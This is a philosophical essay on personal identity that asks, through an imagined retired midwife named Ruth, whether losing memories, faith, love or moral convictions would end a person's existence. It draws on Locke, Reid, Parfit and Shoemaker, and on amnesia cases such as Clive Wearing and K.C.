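# Personal identity and what a person would lose: beliefs, desires, values and cherished memories

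## What it means to ask whether a person would survive a loss

Personal identity is the part of philosophy that deals with what people are and what it takes for a person to continue existing over time. The question has often arisen from thoughts about death. In the *Phaedo*, for example, Plato discussed whether anyone could exist after dying. The modern debate began at the end of the seventeenth century with John Locke, who described a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing in different times and places. One strand of the debate starts from people's claims that they would no longer exist if they lost their deepest values or their most cherished memories, even if someone lived on in their body. Philosophers argue over whether that could be literally true, and psychologists have begun to study who believes it.

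Ruth is an imaginary woman of sixty-four, a retired midwife with two grown children. She grew up on a farm and can still picture the farmhouse room by room. She is a devout Catholic, she loves her children enough to die for them, and she once lost a job because of her sense of right and wrong. She can also think, as nearly everyone can, well enough to follow a conversation, draw a conclusion or decide to put the kettle on. Suppose she lost just one of these things: her childhood memories, her faith, her love for her children, her sense of right and wrong, or her ability to think. Which of these losses, if any, would mean that Ruth was no longer there?

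### Two meanings of "the same person"

Two new white billiard balls are qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because there are two of them. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), adds that if he paints one ball red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self but is still one and the same ball. Likewise, the girl in a photograph from the farm and the woman holding the photograph are numerically one person, Ruth, however little they resemble each other.

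Suppose Ruth loses her faith and her sister remarks, "She's a different person now." The sister means that Ruth has changed. If she meant that Ruth was now numerically a different person, she would be contradicting herself, since "she" refers to one woman, who used to be devout and no longer is. Parfit similarly expects that he might be a different person after his wedding, but notes that this "does not make marriage death". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, Eric Olson argues more generally that asking whether someone is still the person she was assumes that she existed then and exists now, so it cannot be a way of asking whether she exists.

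Strictly speaking, even a haircut makes Ruth qualitatively different from her earlier self, but nobody calls her a different person because of it. The sister is reporting a change that counts, though it is less clear which changes do. In *One—But Not the Same* (2022), Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues mention personality, a person's understanding of herself and a "true self" understood partly in moral terms as candidates, but do not choose among them.

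They also propose a way to find out which sense a speaker has in mind. Outside philosophy, people express numerical identity by using the same name or pronoun throughout a story, as in "She was born on a farm, she became a midwife, she lost her faith." Anyone who accepts this repeated "she" has counted one person. In one of their experiments, readers were given a story about a man who lost either his conscience or all memory of his earlier life in a brain operation. More than nine in ten said that the story described one person, and they said so as readily as readers of a version in which the operation left him unchanged. But they were less willing to agree that he was "still Jim".

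This is good evidence of what speakers take for granted but weaker evidence of what is true, because if Ruth had ceased to exist, people who hadn't noticed would still say "she". Some people do mean the numerical claim. A son who says "My mother died two years ago; I don't know who that woman in the bed is" is deliberately counting two people. He may be expressing grief, or he may be stating what he thinks happened, in which case he needs an argument.

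### Four questions about one loss

A question about Ruth's loss can be any of four, and they have different answers.

To ask whether Ruth would survive a loss is to ask whether she would continue to exist as the numerically same person. Olson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the question should not assume that anyone who stops being a person stops existing. Suppose Ruth fell into an irreversible vegetative state, with no mental life at all. On Locke's definition, the human being left would not be a person, but it doesn't follow that Ruth would be gone. A student who graduates stops being a student and goes on existing, and perhaps a human being can stop being a person in the same way. Whether that is possible depends on which theory of survival is correct.

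Does the loss leave intact what matters in survival? What matters is whatever makes it reasonable for Ruth to care about a future person in the way she cares about herself. If someone will wake up in pain tomorrow, it determines whether Ruth can dread that pain as her own or only pity the person who will feel it. Parfit rejects the natural view that she should dread the pain if and only if the sufferer will be Ruth. Suppose that each half of Ruth's brain could support her whole mental life, and that surgeons destroy one half and transplant the other into a new body. Parfit would say that Ruth survives, since people have survived the loss of half a brain and she would go where her working brain goes. Now suppose instead that the surgeons transplant both halves, into two bodies, and two women wake up. Ruth cannot be both of them, because they are two and she is one, and nothing makes her the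 first rather than the second. So she is neither, and has ceased to exist. Yet she has the same relation to each of these women as she had to the lone survivor of the first operation, and that relation gave her everything she could want from survival. She has therefore lost nothing important, even though neither woman is Ruth. Parfit concludes that most of what matters is the psychological links that ordinarily connect a person's earlier life to her later one.

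David Lewis avoided this problem by holding that in such a case there were two people all along, who shared a body until the surgeons separated them, so nobody ceases to exist. Others deny that Ruth would go with her brain. Jeff McMahan gives a more limited response in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He accepts that identity and reasonable self-concern don't coincide when one person has two successors, but he expects them to coincide in every other case, and he counts it against a theory of identity if they don't. None of the losses on Ruth's list leaves two successors, so if she has reason to dread the later woman's pain as her own, then by McMahan's reasoning there is a strong presumption that the later woman is Ruth.

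Her sister was talking about what kind of person she is. People ask this about themselves in an identity crisis, but they rarely doubt that they are the person who got up that morning.

Ruth might sincerely say that she would rather die than stop loving her children. That tells us how bad she thinks life without that love would be, but not whose life it would be. In a footnote, Parfit distinguishes what gives a person reason for special concern about her future from what makes her survival good. A dreadful future can still be hers, and if it weren't, she could hardly dread it in the usual way. Ruth is also judging that future as she is now, and without that love she might find other things to live for.

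So the question of whether a person would survive a loss can have four different answers. After losing her faith, Ruth may still exist and still have good reason to keep paying into her pension, but be a different sort of woman and find little that seems worth doing.

### The core of a person and the basic capacities

The third Earl of Shaftesbury, an English philosopher of the generation after Locke, was impatient with the idea that a person is lost when memory goes. "What have I to do with that part?" he asked, in a passage that opens Klein's (2013) essay on the self. He was content to lose his memory because he thought he would still be himself as long as he kept his "opinion", which Klein takes to mean his overall outlook, character and moral identity.

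Shaftesbury was naming part of what may be called the core of a person: the beliefs, desires, values and cherished memories that she regards as making her who she is. Because the core depends on what a person regards as central, it can differ even between people who share a belief. Two midwives may have the same faith, which is central to one but which the other would barely miss. The core can also change over time, since Ruth may regard things as central at sixty-four that she did not at twenty. What a person regards as central may also be false. Olson gives the example of a man who believes he is Napoleon and regards being an emperor as central to who he is, though he has never been one. Similarly, Ruth's most cherished memory of the farm could be of a day that never happened.

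The basic capacities, by contrast, are the abilities to be conscious, to reason and to form simple intentions. Nearly all people share them, so they don't distinguish Ruth from her neighbours. McMahan makes much the same distinction between a person's basic psychological capacities and the particular contents of her mental life. Contents such as Ruth's faith require some ability to think, but she could lose her faith and still think perfectly well.

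On Ruth's list, the childhood memories, the faith and the love for her children belong to her core, and the ability to think is a basic capacity. Her sense of right and wrong is harder to place. Her particular convictions, which she lost a job over, belong to her core if anything does. Most adults have the bare ability to tell right from wrong, but a person could lose it and still be conscious, reason and act on simple intentions. So it matters whether someone imagines Ruth losing her convictions or that ability.

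The philosopher Peter Unger uses "core" the other way round. By "core psychology" he means a person's basic mental capacities, and he puts memories, character and values under "distinctive psychology". When Unger writes that a person survives with her core psychology, he means that she keeps those capacities, whether or not she keeps her faith or remembers her children.

### Four families of answers

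What Ruth can survive depends on what sort of thing she is. On psychological views, a future being is Ruth if it inherits her mental features in the right way, through a chain of states such as memories, beliefs and intentions. On brain-based views, she survives as long as enough of her brain keeps working to support a mind. McMahan defends a view of this kind, and Unger, in *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value* (1990), offers an account that is "psychologically aimed" but "physically based". Animalists hold that we are organisms and survive as organisms do. On soul views, Ruth either is a non-physical substance or has one that makes her the same over time, and she lasts as long as it does.

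Suppose Ruth loses the first four things on her list together and keeps the fifth. An animalist would say she clearly survives, since the organism is still alive. McMahan would agree because her brain can still produce consciousness, and his criterion does not require any particular mental content to carry over. A believer in souls can also agree, provided her soul has stayed where it was. Only psychological views put her survival in doubt. She might survive even on these views, because she would keep her adult memories, her English, her knowledge of midwifery and her taste for strong tea, and defenders of these views disagree about which mental features must be inherited. Still, the doubt is not marginal, as Olson reports that most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century have held some kind of psychological view.

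The views divide differently if Ruth loses the ability to think. If she also permanently loses all consciousness, an animalist can still say that she is the patient in the bed, but McMahan cannot. If she still feels warmth and pain but cannot reason about them, McMahan would also say that she survives.

### What an imagined case can show

Ruth's losses are a thought experiment, and much of the argument among these families of theories relies on stranger ones. Thought experiments are attractive because they let us change one thing at a time. We can imagine Ruth losing her faith while everything else about her stays the same. A person with dementia loses memory, character and reasoning together, over years, so an observer cannot easily tell which loss had which effect.

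Kathleen Wilkes wrote a book, *Real People* (1988), in favour of studying personal identity without imaginary cases. Carol Rovane, in *Peter Unger Identity, Consciousness and Value* (1994), a critical notice of Unger's book, thought Wilkes's discussion much needed but "unduly dismissive". One common complaint about imaginary cases is that our concept of a person depends on ordinary facts, so we shouldn't expect it to apply once we imagine those facts away. Parfit accepts this but still uses such cases "to discover, not what the truth is, but what we believe". He thinks they do this best in the first person, when the reader asks "Will that be me?", and that they reveal a conviction that the answer must be a plain yes or no. He argues that this conviction is false.

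Our beliefs can also conflict with one another. McMahan describes a machine that can make an exact living copy of a person without harming the original. A soldier facing certain death on a mission can have a copy made and choose which of them will go. Judging by self-interest alone, most people would send the copy without hesitation, so a copy's survival seems a poor substitute for one's own. McMahan then describes a Pentagon worker who has a minute before a nuclear missile lands, just enough time to have a copy made in Alaska. Most people think it would be better to have the copy made, which McMahan finds hard to reconcile with the first reaction. More detail would not resolve the conflict, because we already know exactly what will happen in both cases. He thinks we are unsure what matters to us.

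The wording of a case can also determine how readers answer it. If a story ends with "Would she still be Ruth?", some readers will say whether she still exists and others whether she has changed. It is safer to ask how many women the story contains, or whether Ruth should dread the later woman's toothache. The toothache question is about what Ruth ought to care about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, philosophers generally intend such cases this way, and a survey of what people actually care about would not answer the question.

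We cannot learn everything we need to know from stories. Madden (2024) observes in *Personal Identity and the Self* that nobody can establish by thought alone either that we are brains or that we are organisms. If Ruth is an organism, she would survive losing her love for her children, even if a reader feels certain that she would not.

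## Memories: whether forgetting one's past would end one's existence

Suppose that an illness permanently destroys all of Ruth's memories of her childhood. Everything else on her list is unchanged. She remembers what she had for lunch yesterday, and she knows from photographs that there was a girl on a farm, but she can no longer remember being that girl.

### How far back a person reaches

John Locke would have said that Ruth is the same human being as the girl but no longer the same person. In *An essay concerning human understanding*, he held that a person extends back only as far as her consciousness of past thoughts and actions. If Ruth is conscious of letting the hens out one morning, in the way that she is conscious of what she is doing now, then she is the person who let them out, however long ago it was. Locke wrote that if he remembered seeing Noah's flood as he remembered seeing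 the Thames overflow last winter, he could not doubt that he had been at both.

This sounds less strange given how Locke used the words "man" and "person". By "man" he meant a living human animal, which stays the same as long as one life continues in it, much as an oak does. By "person" he meant a thinking being that is aware of itself over time. To separate the two, he imagined that the soul of a prince, carrying the consciousness of the prince's past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Locke thought everyone would see that the result is the same person as the prince, "accountable only for the prince's actions". But he thought nobody would call him the same man as the prince, and that his neighbours would take him for the cobbler.

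Many readers agree about the prince, but it is harder to say why, because he brings more than memories with him. Locke gives him "all its princely thoughts", which presumably include his ambitions and opinions. To test whether memory is what matters, we need a case like Ruth's, in which memory goes and the rest stays.

Locke considered the objection that if I wholly lose the memory of some part of my life, I am still the person who did what I did then. He replied that "I" here refers only to the man, not the person. He noted that the law does not punish a sane man for what he did when mad, and that we describe someone in such a state as "not himself". The law does punish a drunkard for what he cannot remember doing, but Locke attributed this to the limits of evidence, since a court can prove that the man did it but not that he has forgotten it. Locke thought it reasonable to expect that on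 Judgement Day, when nothing is hidden, nobody would have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

Locke called "person" a "forensic term", which we use to assign actions and their merit. So if the girl on the farm once stole from the collection plate, Locke would say that Ruth can no longer fairly be blamed for it. It doesn't follow that the illness killed Ruth. The woman who wakes up afterwards has lost the early part of her life, but she remembers last week, so by Locke's account she is the person who was there last week. There would be a new person, "beginning a new account from a new period", only if she lost all consciousness of her past, with no way of getting it back.

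### The king of China

Leibniz described a total loss of memory in *Discourse on metaphysics* in 1686, some years before Locke published his chapter on identity. A man is offered the chance to become king of China at once, on condition that he forgets what he has been, as if he were born anew. Leibniz asks whether this would not be the same, "practically, or as far as the effects could be perceived", as if the man were annihilated and a king of China created in his place. Leibniz says the man would have no reason to want this.

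Leibniz did not think that the man would cease to exist. In the same section he says that no substance perishes, although it can become completely different. The man's soul is a substance, so it would be there on the throne. Leibniz compares the souls of animals, which he thought could pass through any number of transformations, like a caterpillar becoming a butterfly. They continue to exist, but since they have no knowledge of themselves, it is as if they had perished from a moral point of view. A human soul remains the same morally, and "constitutes the same person", because it remembers. Without memory it could not deserve reward or punishment, and living for ever would not be desirable.

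Leibniz concludes that a man who forgot everything would still exist as a substance, but would no longer be a person who can answer for his life and would lose his reason for looking forward to what comes next. Leibniz is mostly concerned with what matters in survival, but he thinks the man would survive.

Leibniz's argument depends heavily on the phrase "as if he were born anew". A newborn has no character, attachments or language, and if the king has none of the man's either, it is hard to see what the man would gain. But suppose the king has the man's dry humour, his temper and his horror of cruelty, and is fond, without knowing why, of the songs the man's mother used to sing. This king has forgotten just as much, but it is much less clear that the man should regard the bargain as annihilation. Leibniz also asks only about a benefit. The man might be indifferent to the king's throne and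 still feel uneasy on learning that the king will have toothache.

### The officer who forgot the orchard

The best-known objection to Locke comes from Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, which appeared in 1785. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy standard, and at that time he remembers the flogging. In old age he becomes a general, and by then he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. If memory makes a person the same, then:

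1. The officer remembers the flogging, so the officer is the boy.
2. The general remembers capturing the standard, so the general is the officer.
3. Therefore the general is the boy.
4. The general cannot remember the flogging, so the general is not the boy.

The third step relies on the transitivity of identity, the principle that if A is identical with B, and B with C, then A is identical with C. Remembering isn't transitive, since the general can remember a time when he remembered something he has now forgotten. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* explains, the contradiction depends on both halves of the theory. Steps 1 and 2 assume that remembering is enough to be the same person, and step 4 assumes that it is required.

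Ruth's illness puts her in the general's position. The day before it, she remembered the farm. The day after it, she has forgotten the farm but remembers the day before. If personal identity depends on memory, she is the girl on the farm because a chain of memories connects them, but she is also not that girl because she no longer remembers being her.

One reply to Reid is that Locke never held the theory he attacked. Olson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it uncertain whether Locke did. Locke may have meant only to say which past actions a person can be held accountable for, and accountability need not be transitive. We can blame the officer for the orchard and not the general without contradicting ourselves. This reading would clear Locke of the contradiction, but then he would not have told us whether the general was ever at school. Most of Locke's successors have preferred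 to drop the requirement in step 4 and say that the general is the boy because overlapping chains of memory connect them through the officer. On their theory, Ruth is still the girl, and forgetting the farm does not cut her off from her childhood.

Reid also thought that Locke had confused personal identity with the evidence for it. My memory of doing something is excellent evidence that I did it, but it can't make me the person who did it, any more than a witness's testimony can bring about the crime. We also have other kinds of evidence. Reid knew who had given birth to him and nursed him, though he remembered neither.

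He also objected that consciousness flows like a river and stops in sound sleep, so a person who consisted in it would not last from one minute to the next. This seems to me less damaging to a modern follower of Locke than the example of the officer. A person could last through brief and interrupted conscious states, just as a football match lasts ninety minutes although no kick does, and resumes after half-time. The objection is stronger against Locke himself, because he held that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence, and a consciousness that stops in sleep would have to begin again on waking.

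### Butler's circle

Half a century before Reid, Joseph Butler made a shorter objection in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed*. He wrote that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal Identity", just as knowledge cannot constitute the truth that is known. Ayers points out that Leibniz had earlier said much the same, though less elegantly.

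Suppose Ruth has a false memory of feeding a lamb from a bottle. Her sister fed it, but Ruth has heard the story so often that she now pictures herself doing it. She doesn't really remember feeding the lamb, and the obvious explanation is that she isn't the one who fed it. But then we need to know who Ruth is to know which of her apparent memories are genuine, so we can't use her genuine memories to settle who she is.

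Locke had come close to seeing this. He admitted that, for all we know, an action done by one thinking substance might appear to another as its own. He trusted God's goodness to ensure that nobody was punished because of such a mistake. But if consciousness of an action makes it mine, it is difficult to say what the mistake would be.

Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, suggested how to break the circle. Ordinarily, someone remembers an event only if she herself was aware of it at the time. Shoemaker defined a broader notion, quasi-memory, which requires only that someone or other was aware of it. Ruth quasi-remembers feeding the lamb if three things are true:

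- She has an apparent memory of feeding it.
- Someone had an experience of feeding it to which her apparent memory corresponds.
- Her apparent memory came about, in the right kind of way, because of that experience.

None of these conditions depends on who had the experience. Remembering can then be defined as quasi-remembering one's own experience, and a theory of personal identity can use quasi-memory without presupposing personal identity. Ruth's false memory fails the third condition because it came from hearing her sister talk.

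Shoemaker says that, as things are, all quasi-remembering is remembering. Derek Parfit adopted the concept of quasi-memory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and imagined a case in which the two differ. Surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Venice, but she wakes up seeming to remember looking across the water there at a white church against a thundercloud. Paul confirms that he saw exactly that. Jane has learned, from a first-person point of view, something about what it was like to be there, though she should not conclude that she was there herself.

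Some philosophers doubt that quasi-memory makes sense, partly because we seem to remember who was there as well as what happened. If Ruth remembers her sister shouting at the priest, she may be right about the shouting but have mistaken her sister's double for her sister. If she remembers shouting at him herself, she can misremember, but according to Shoemaker she can't remember the shouting fully and accurately and be wrong only about who shouted. She could make that mistake if quasi-memory is possible. Morgan thinks the idea of a memory-like relation to someone else's past is a mistake. John McDowell has argued that theories that rely on quasi-memory are still open to Butler's objection. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) criticises his argument by distinguishing two ways in which a memory might be safe from errors about who was there.

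Marya Schechtman has a different worry, that what a memory is about depends partly on the rest of the mind it belongs to. Some of its content must then be lost when it moves to another mind. Ruth remembers the farmhouse kitchen as *our* kitchen, with *Mum* at the stove, and it is not obvious what would be left of that memory in a stranger's mind. Sven Bernecker replies in *Further thoughts on memory* that amnesia and multiple personality make her view doubtful as a claim about real minds. Amnesia seems to count against it because patients sometimes keep a few clear memories after losing nearly all the memories surrounding them.

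After a road accident, a man known as R.B. could recall events from his life in detail but said the memories did not feel like his own. Stanley Klein and Shaun Nichols took this to show that the feeling of ownership is separate from the rest of the memory. *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* argues that their reading is untenable. Even if they were right, R.B. would be remembering his own past, not quasi-remembering someone else's.

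I think quasi-memory answers Butler's version of the circularity objection, so long as we can explain "the right kind of way" without saying that the memory must have stayed in one person. A memory trace in a brain might provide that explanation. But answering the objection doesn't make the memory theory true. Someone could accept everything Shoemaker says about quasi-memory and still doubt that Ruth needs quasi-memories to go on existing.

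### Why cherished memories should count for more

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished three kinds of memory: episodic memory of particular events in one's own life, semantic memory of facts, and procedural memory of how to do things. Ruth remembers delivering her first baby (episodic), that the hospital closed in the nineties (semantic), and how to turn a baby in the womb (procedural). To tell the first two apart, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people remember *that* Napoleon was defeated at Waterloo, but nobody now alive can remember him *being* defeated. Reid classed factual memory as belief or knowledge rather than memory.

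Locke's account requires episodic memory. If Ruth has forgotten that she used to let the hens out and her sister tells her, she will know it only as a biographer might.

When people say that they would not survive losing their memories, they usually mean their cherished memories, not all their episodic ones. Ruth commuted to the hospital for thirty years and still remembers many of the drives, including one wet Tuesday behind a tractor. Her memory of that Tuesday takes her consciousness back to an earlier action just as surely as her memory of holding her newborn daughter does. If memories count by linking a person to her past, the two should count equally, and if the number of memories matters, her memories of commuting may do more to keep her in existence than her memories of her children.

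Giving more weight to memories that set one person apart from another doesn't help here, because nobody else was in Ruth's car behind that tractor, so that memory would get more weight too. Parfit suggested a similar weighting for psychological links in general, because everyone who speaks English shares a vast number of memories of how to speak it.

Ruth's cherished memories are the ones she cares about. She goes back to them, would grieve if they faded, and would mention them if you asked her what her life had been about. These are good reasons to think she would lose more by forgetting her daughter's birth than by forgetting the tractor. They bear on how good her life is and what kind of person she takes herself to be, but I can't see how they bear on whether she still exists.

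A defender of cherished memories might answer that other parts of a person depend on them. Perhaps Ruth loves her daughter as she does because she remembers holding her, and is patient with frightened people because she remembers being frightened herself. If she would lose that love and patience along with the memories, then losing the memories would be a much larger loss than it appears. Whether she would is partly an empirical question, and people with amnesia give us some idea of the answer.

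### People who have lost their past

Shoemaker thought that a person could survive losing every memory of her own past, provided that enough else remained. In *Personal Identity* (1984), which he wrote with Richard Swinburne, he treated memory as one of several ways in which a person's earlier mental life shapes her later one. Her character, tastes, beliefs and skills also persist, and their earlier states cause their later ones. If Ruth was stubborn, for example, the later woman would have to be stubborn because Ruth was, and not just by coincidence.

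In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks described a patient he called Jimmie G., the "lost mariner". Years of heavy drinking had damaged Jimmie's memory. When they met in 1975 he was forty-nine, but he believed that it was 1945 and that he was nineteen and in the Navy. He talked vividly about his school days and his time in submarines, and he still knew Morse code. But he remembered almost nothing of the three decades since, and he forgot anyone he had just met within minutes. He was terrified when Sacks showed him his face in a mirror, but he soon forgot the incident.

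Jimmie was friendly and quick at puzzles. He recognised his brother with real feeling, though he couldn't understand why his brother looked so old. Sacks wondered how much of a person was left, and asked the nuns at the home whether they thought Jimmie had a soul. They told him to watch Jimmie in chapel. There, Jimmie took part in the Mass with a steady attention that Sacks had not seen in him before. Music, art and later the garden absorbed him just as deeply.

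Jimmie is also a real-life counterpart of Reid's officer. In 1975 he remembered being the sailor of 1945. He was still in the Navy in 1960, when he presumably remembered 1945 as well. If remembering being someone is enough to make you that person, then the man of 1960 and the man of 1975 are both the sailor, and so they are the same person. But if remembering is also required, they are not the same person, because the man of 1975 had no memory of 1960.

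But Jimmie remembered his youth, so his loss was not total. A Canadian known as K.C. came closer. He injured his brain in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was thirty, and psychologists studied him for more than twenty years. Tulving reported in *Episodic Memory* (2002) that K.C. could not recollect a single event from his life before or after the accident. He still knew many facts about himself, such as where he had lived as a child, which schools he had gone to and what car he had owned. He could play chess and the organ, and he had excellent manners and a quiet sense of humour.

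He also could not imagine his own future, or say what he might be doing later the same day. Yet when Donna Kwan and colleagues (2012) offered him choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, he was about as willing to wait as healthy people were, although he could not say what he would use the reward for. Choices on a questionnaire are weak evidence of what someone cares about, but these suggest that a man can take his own future into account even if he cannot remember his past.

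If being the same person required episodic memory, K.C. would not be the man who owned the car, and by the afternoon he would not be the man who had eaten breakfast that morning. His body would have housed a long series of people, each lasting a few minutes and all with the same sense of humour. I don't think anyone who played chess with him would have believed that.

Clive Wearing, an English musician, seemed to believe something like the view that forgetting one's past ends one's existence. He lost nearly all his episodic memories to a brain infection in 1985, and could hold on to new ones only for moments. He filled a diary with announcements that he was now awake for the first time, and crossed out the earlier entries as false. He recognised the handwriting as his but denied having been conscious when he wrote them. Locke's account comes uncomfortably close to agreeing with him. But he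 had written them, and he had kept his attachment to his wife. He greeted her with overwhelming joy whenever she came into the room, even if she had left only minutes earlier. He could also still play the piano and conduct a choir.

So attachments can outlast the memories of how they began. Remembering is largely reconstruction, and Rau (2016) argues in *The Author, Not the Tale* that the self is the system that does the reconstructing, not the sum of our memories. Parts of that system can keep working when explicit memory is gone, so it should not surprise us that attachments last. Rau treats this as a separate question from personal identity, but his account removes one reason for thinking that a person must cease to exist when she loses her memories.

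David Wiggins, in *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness*, is very sceptical of the view that memory is no essential part of what a person is. He is drawn to the idea that a person is essentially a sort of "self-recorder", aware of her own progress through time. Ruth can accept this. To be a self-recorder she needs to be able to keep a record, and she still could if she forgot the farm. K.C. is a harder case for Wiggins because he could no longer keep a record at all.

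All of these patients changed in other ways besides losing their memories. K.C. was outgoing and fond of risk before his accident, and placid afterwards. When Tulving asked him to describe his personality, he described himself as his mother now saw him, quieter than before, although he remembered nothing he had done since the change. His change in character would support the claim that he did not survive the accident better than his memory loss would.

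## Values and ideals: survival by degrees

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgeons give him an obnoxious new character. Like Shoemaker, he allows that a person could survive complete amnesia if enough of the rest of her mind remained. For Ruth, the rest includes her faith, her love for her children and the convictions she lost a job over. Losing these might end her existence, though forgetting the farm would not. Parfit's theory offers a way to measure how much of her would be lost along with them.

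### Links and chains

The theory starts from direct links between a person at one time and a person at another. Ruth has such a link with her earlier self when she remembers something she did then, when she carries out an intention she formed then, or when she still has a belief, desire or trait that she had then. Parfit uses these links to define three terms:

- Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct links. There may be thousands of them between two times in a life, or only one.
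- Connectedness is strong if the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold from day to day in the lives of nearly all actual people.
- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

His criterion of personal identity uses continuity. A later woman is Ruth if and only if she is psychologically continuous with Ruth, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with Ruth. The criterion could not use strong connectedness instead because, like remembering in the story of Reid's officer, strong connectedness is not transitive. Ruth may have been strongly connected on each day of her life with herself the day before, yet not be strongly connected now with the girl on the farm.

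Accounts differ on what the right kind of cause is. On the narrowest, only a normal cause qualifies, but Parfit counts many causes as normal, including growing older, reacting to experience and setting out to reform oneself. On this account, if Ruth gradually loses her faith in the years after a friend's death, her character is continuous however different she is at the end, but it would not be if a surgeon removed her faith by tampering with her brain.

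### What small losses add up to

Suppose that every year Ruth keeps 95 per cent of the links she still has with herself at thirty-four. After two years she has 95 per cent of 95 per cent, or about 90 per cent, and after *n* years she has 0.95 to the power *n*. At sixty-four, thirty years later, she has 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent.

Each year she lost a twentieth of her remaining links, or about one in seven thousand on an average day. From each day to the next she kept far more than the half that strong connectedness requires, so the chain never came close to breaking, and she is fully continuous with the woman of thirty-four. But she is no longer strongly connected to that woman, because nearly four-fifths of the links have gone. The total fell below half during the fourteenth year, though nobody would have noticed a change that year.

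Real minds don't lose their contents at a steady rate. Ruth forgets most lunches within a week and will probably never forget how to speak English. Suppose instead that a fifth of her links are permanent and that she keeps nine-tenths of the others each year. After thirty years she has 23 per cent, about the same as at the steady rate. After sixty years she has 20 per cent, where the steady rate would have left her with 5. In the long run, then, how far connectedness falls depends on how much of a person is permanent, and much of that may be like her English, which she shares with millions.

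Parfit thinks it matters how many direct psychological connections a person keeps (connectedness), even if the overlapping chain of connections (continuity) is unbroken. If only continuity mattered, Ruth should not mind learning that in two days she will remember nothing that happened before tomorrow. Nor should she mind ceasing to love her children, which could also happen without breaking continuity. Most people would mind both very much, and he thinks they would have good reasons. His article *Personal Identity* (1971) suggested that connectedness was the more important of the two relations. By 1984 he believed that both mattered and knew of no argument for ranking them.

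However, having fewer links to an earlier self is not always worse. Parfit imagines a hypnotist ridding him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected with his earlier self, but he would be glad of the change. He also imagines that only two things give his life meaning, the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner, and that he is about to fuse with a Conservative who hates Wagner. The result would be a tone-deaf floating voter, which he thinks might be nearly as bad as death. He concludes that the value to him of his relation to a future person depends both on how closely connected they are and on how good he thinks that person's features are.

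He can use his opinion of the features to decide whether to welcome such a future, but not to work out whether he will be there. If the hypnotist had taken away five things he was proud of instead of five he disliked, he would have lost the same number of links. He would have had much more to regret, but no more reason to think that he had ceased to exist.

### Why later selves follow connectedness

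Parfit imagines people with everlasting bodies, whose memories, plans and traits fade over five hundred years or so. One of them says, "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas." If she uses "I" for everyone continuous with her, her listeners can't tell whether she remembers the mountains, or whether the explorer was anything like her. Parfit suggests that such people would do better to use "I" only for the part of their lives to which they have the strongest links, and to call the rest their earlier and later selves. These selves have to be distinguished by connectedness, which weakens with distance in time, because continuity runs unbroken through the whole life.

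He thinks we could talk in the same way after a marked change of character, style of life or ideals, and that novelists already do. He quotes Proust on the dread of a future without the people we love, and on the crueller thought that by then we might not even miss them. Proust writes that not missing them "would be in a real sense the death of ourself", followed by a resurrection as someone who does not care about them.

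In the 1971 article, Parfit took talk of successive selves quite literally. If he said "It will not be me, but one of my future selves," he meant that there was no underlying person who was both him and that future self. Someone else could say "It will be you" of the same future, and neither would be mistaken, because the choice of words was up to the speaker. By 1984 he was warning readers against taking such talk too literally. He compared it with the way historians divide English history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England without implying that these were three countries. He added that it only suits lives with a sharp break in them. Ruth's steady loss of a twentieth a year has no such break, so it is better to say how closely she is connected with her earlier self than to look for the year in which a new self began.

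*Personal Identity and Rationality* (Parfit 1982) grants the objection that the whole of Ruth's life is equally hers, but calls this truth superficial. If Darwin was right, the birds outside Parfit's window are literally his very distant cousins, and in one sense they are as much his relatives as his children are, but nobody would think they had a claim to an equal share of his estate. In the same way, every part of Ruth's future is hers, but the links that make it hers are weaker for some parts than for others. Parfit argues that it need not be irrational for her to care less about the parts with weaker links. This would make little difference to her plans for the next few years, because her links with herself in five months may be as close as her links with herself in five minutes, but it could affect how a woman of twenty thinks about being seventy.

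But our concern for a future self does not have to shrink as connectedness does. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), part of a dissertation that accepts most of Parfit's theory, argues that we may mind losing psychological connections less when the loss brings us closer to the person we want to be. A nervous student midwife may have little in common with the calm woman she hopes to be at forty, and may care about that woman more because of the difference.

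### The Russian and his promise

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he says. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self". She promises. By middle age he has lost his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

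Normally the landowner could release his wife from her promise. Parfit compares a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should obey. We make an exception when a person's judgement is impaired, as when a smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes begs for one. But the landowner is in his right mind, and his wife knows it. If she shares the usual view of promises, she can believe that she is still bound only if the man asking her to break the promise is, in some sense, not the man she made it to.

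Parfit thinks she might plausibly believe this. She loves the young man she married, not the cynic he has become, and doing what her husband now asks might seem to her a betrayal of that young man. It may seem to her closer to the truth to say that the young man has "in a sense" ceased to exist than to say simply that he and her husband are the same person. According to Parfit, an event in a life can be like a death in certain ways, but not in all.

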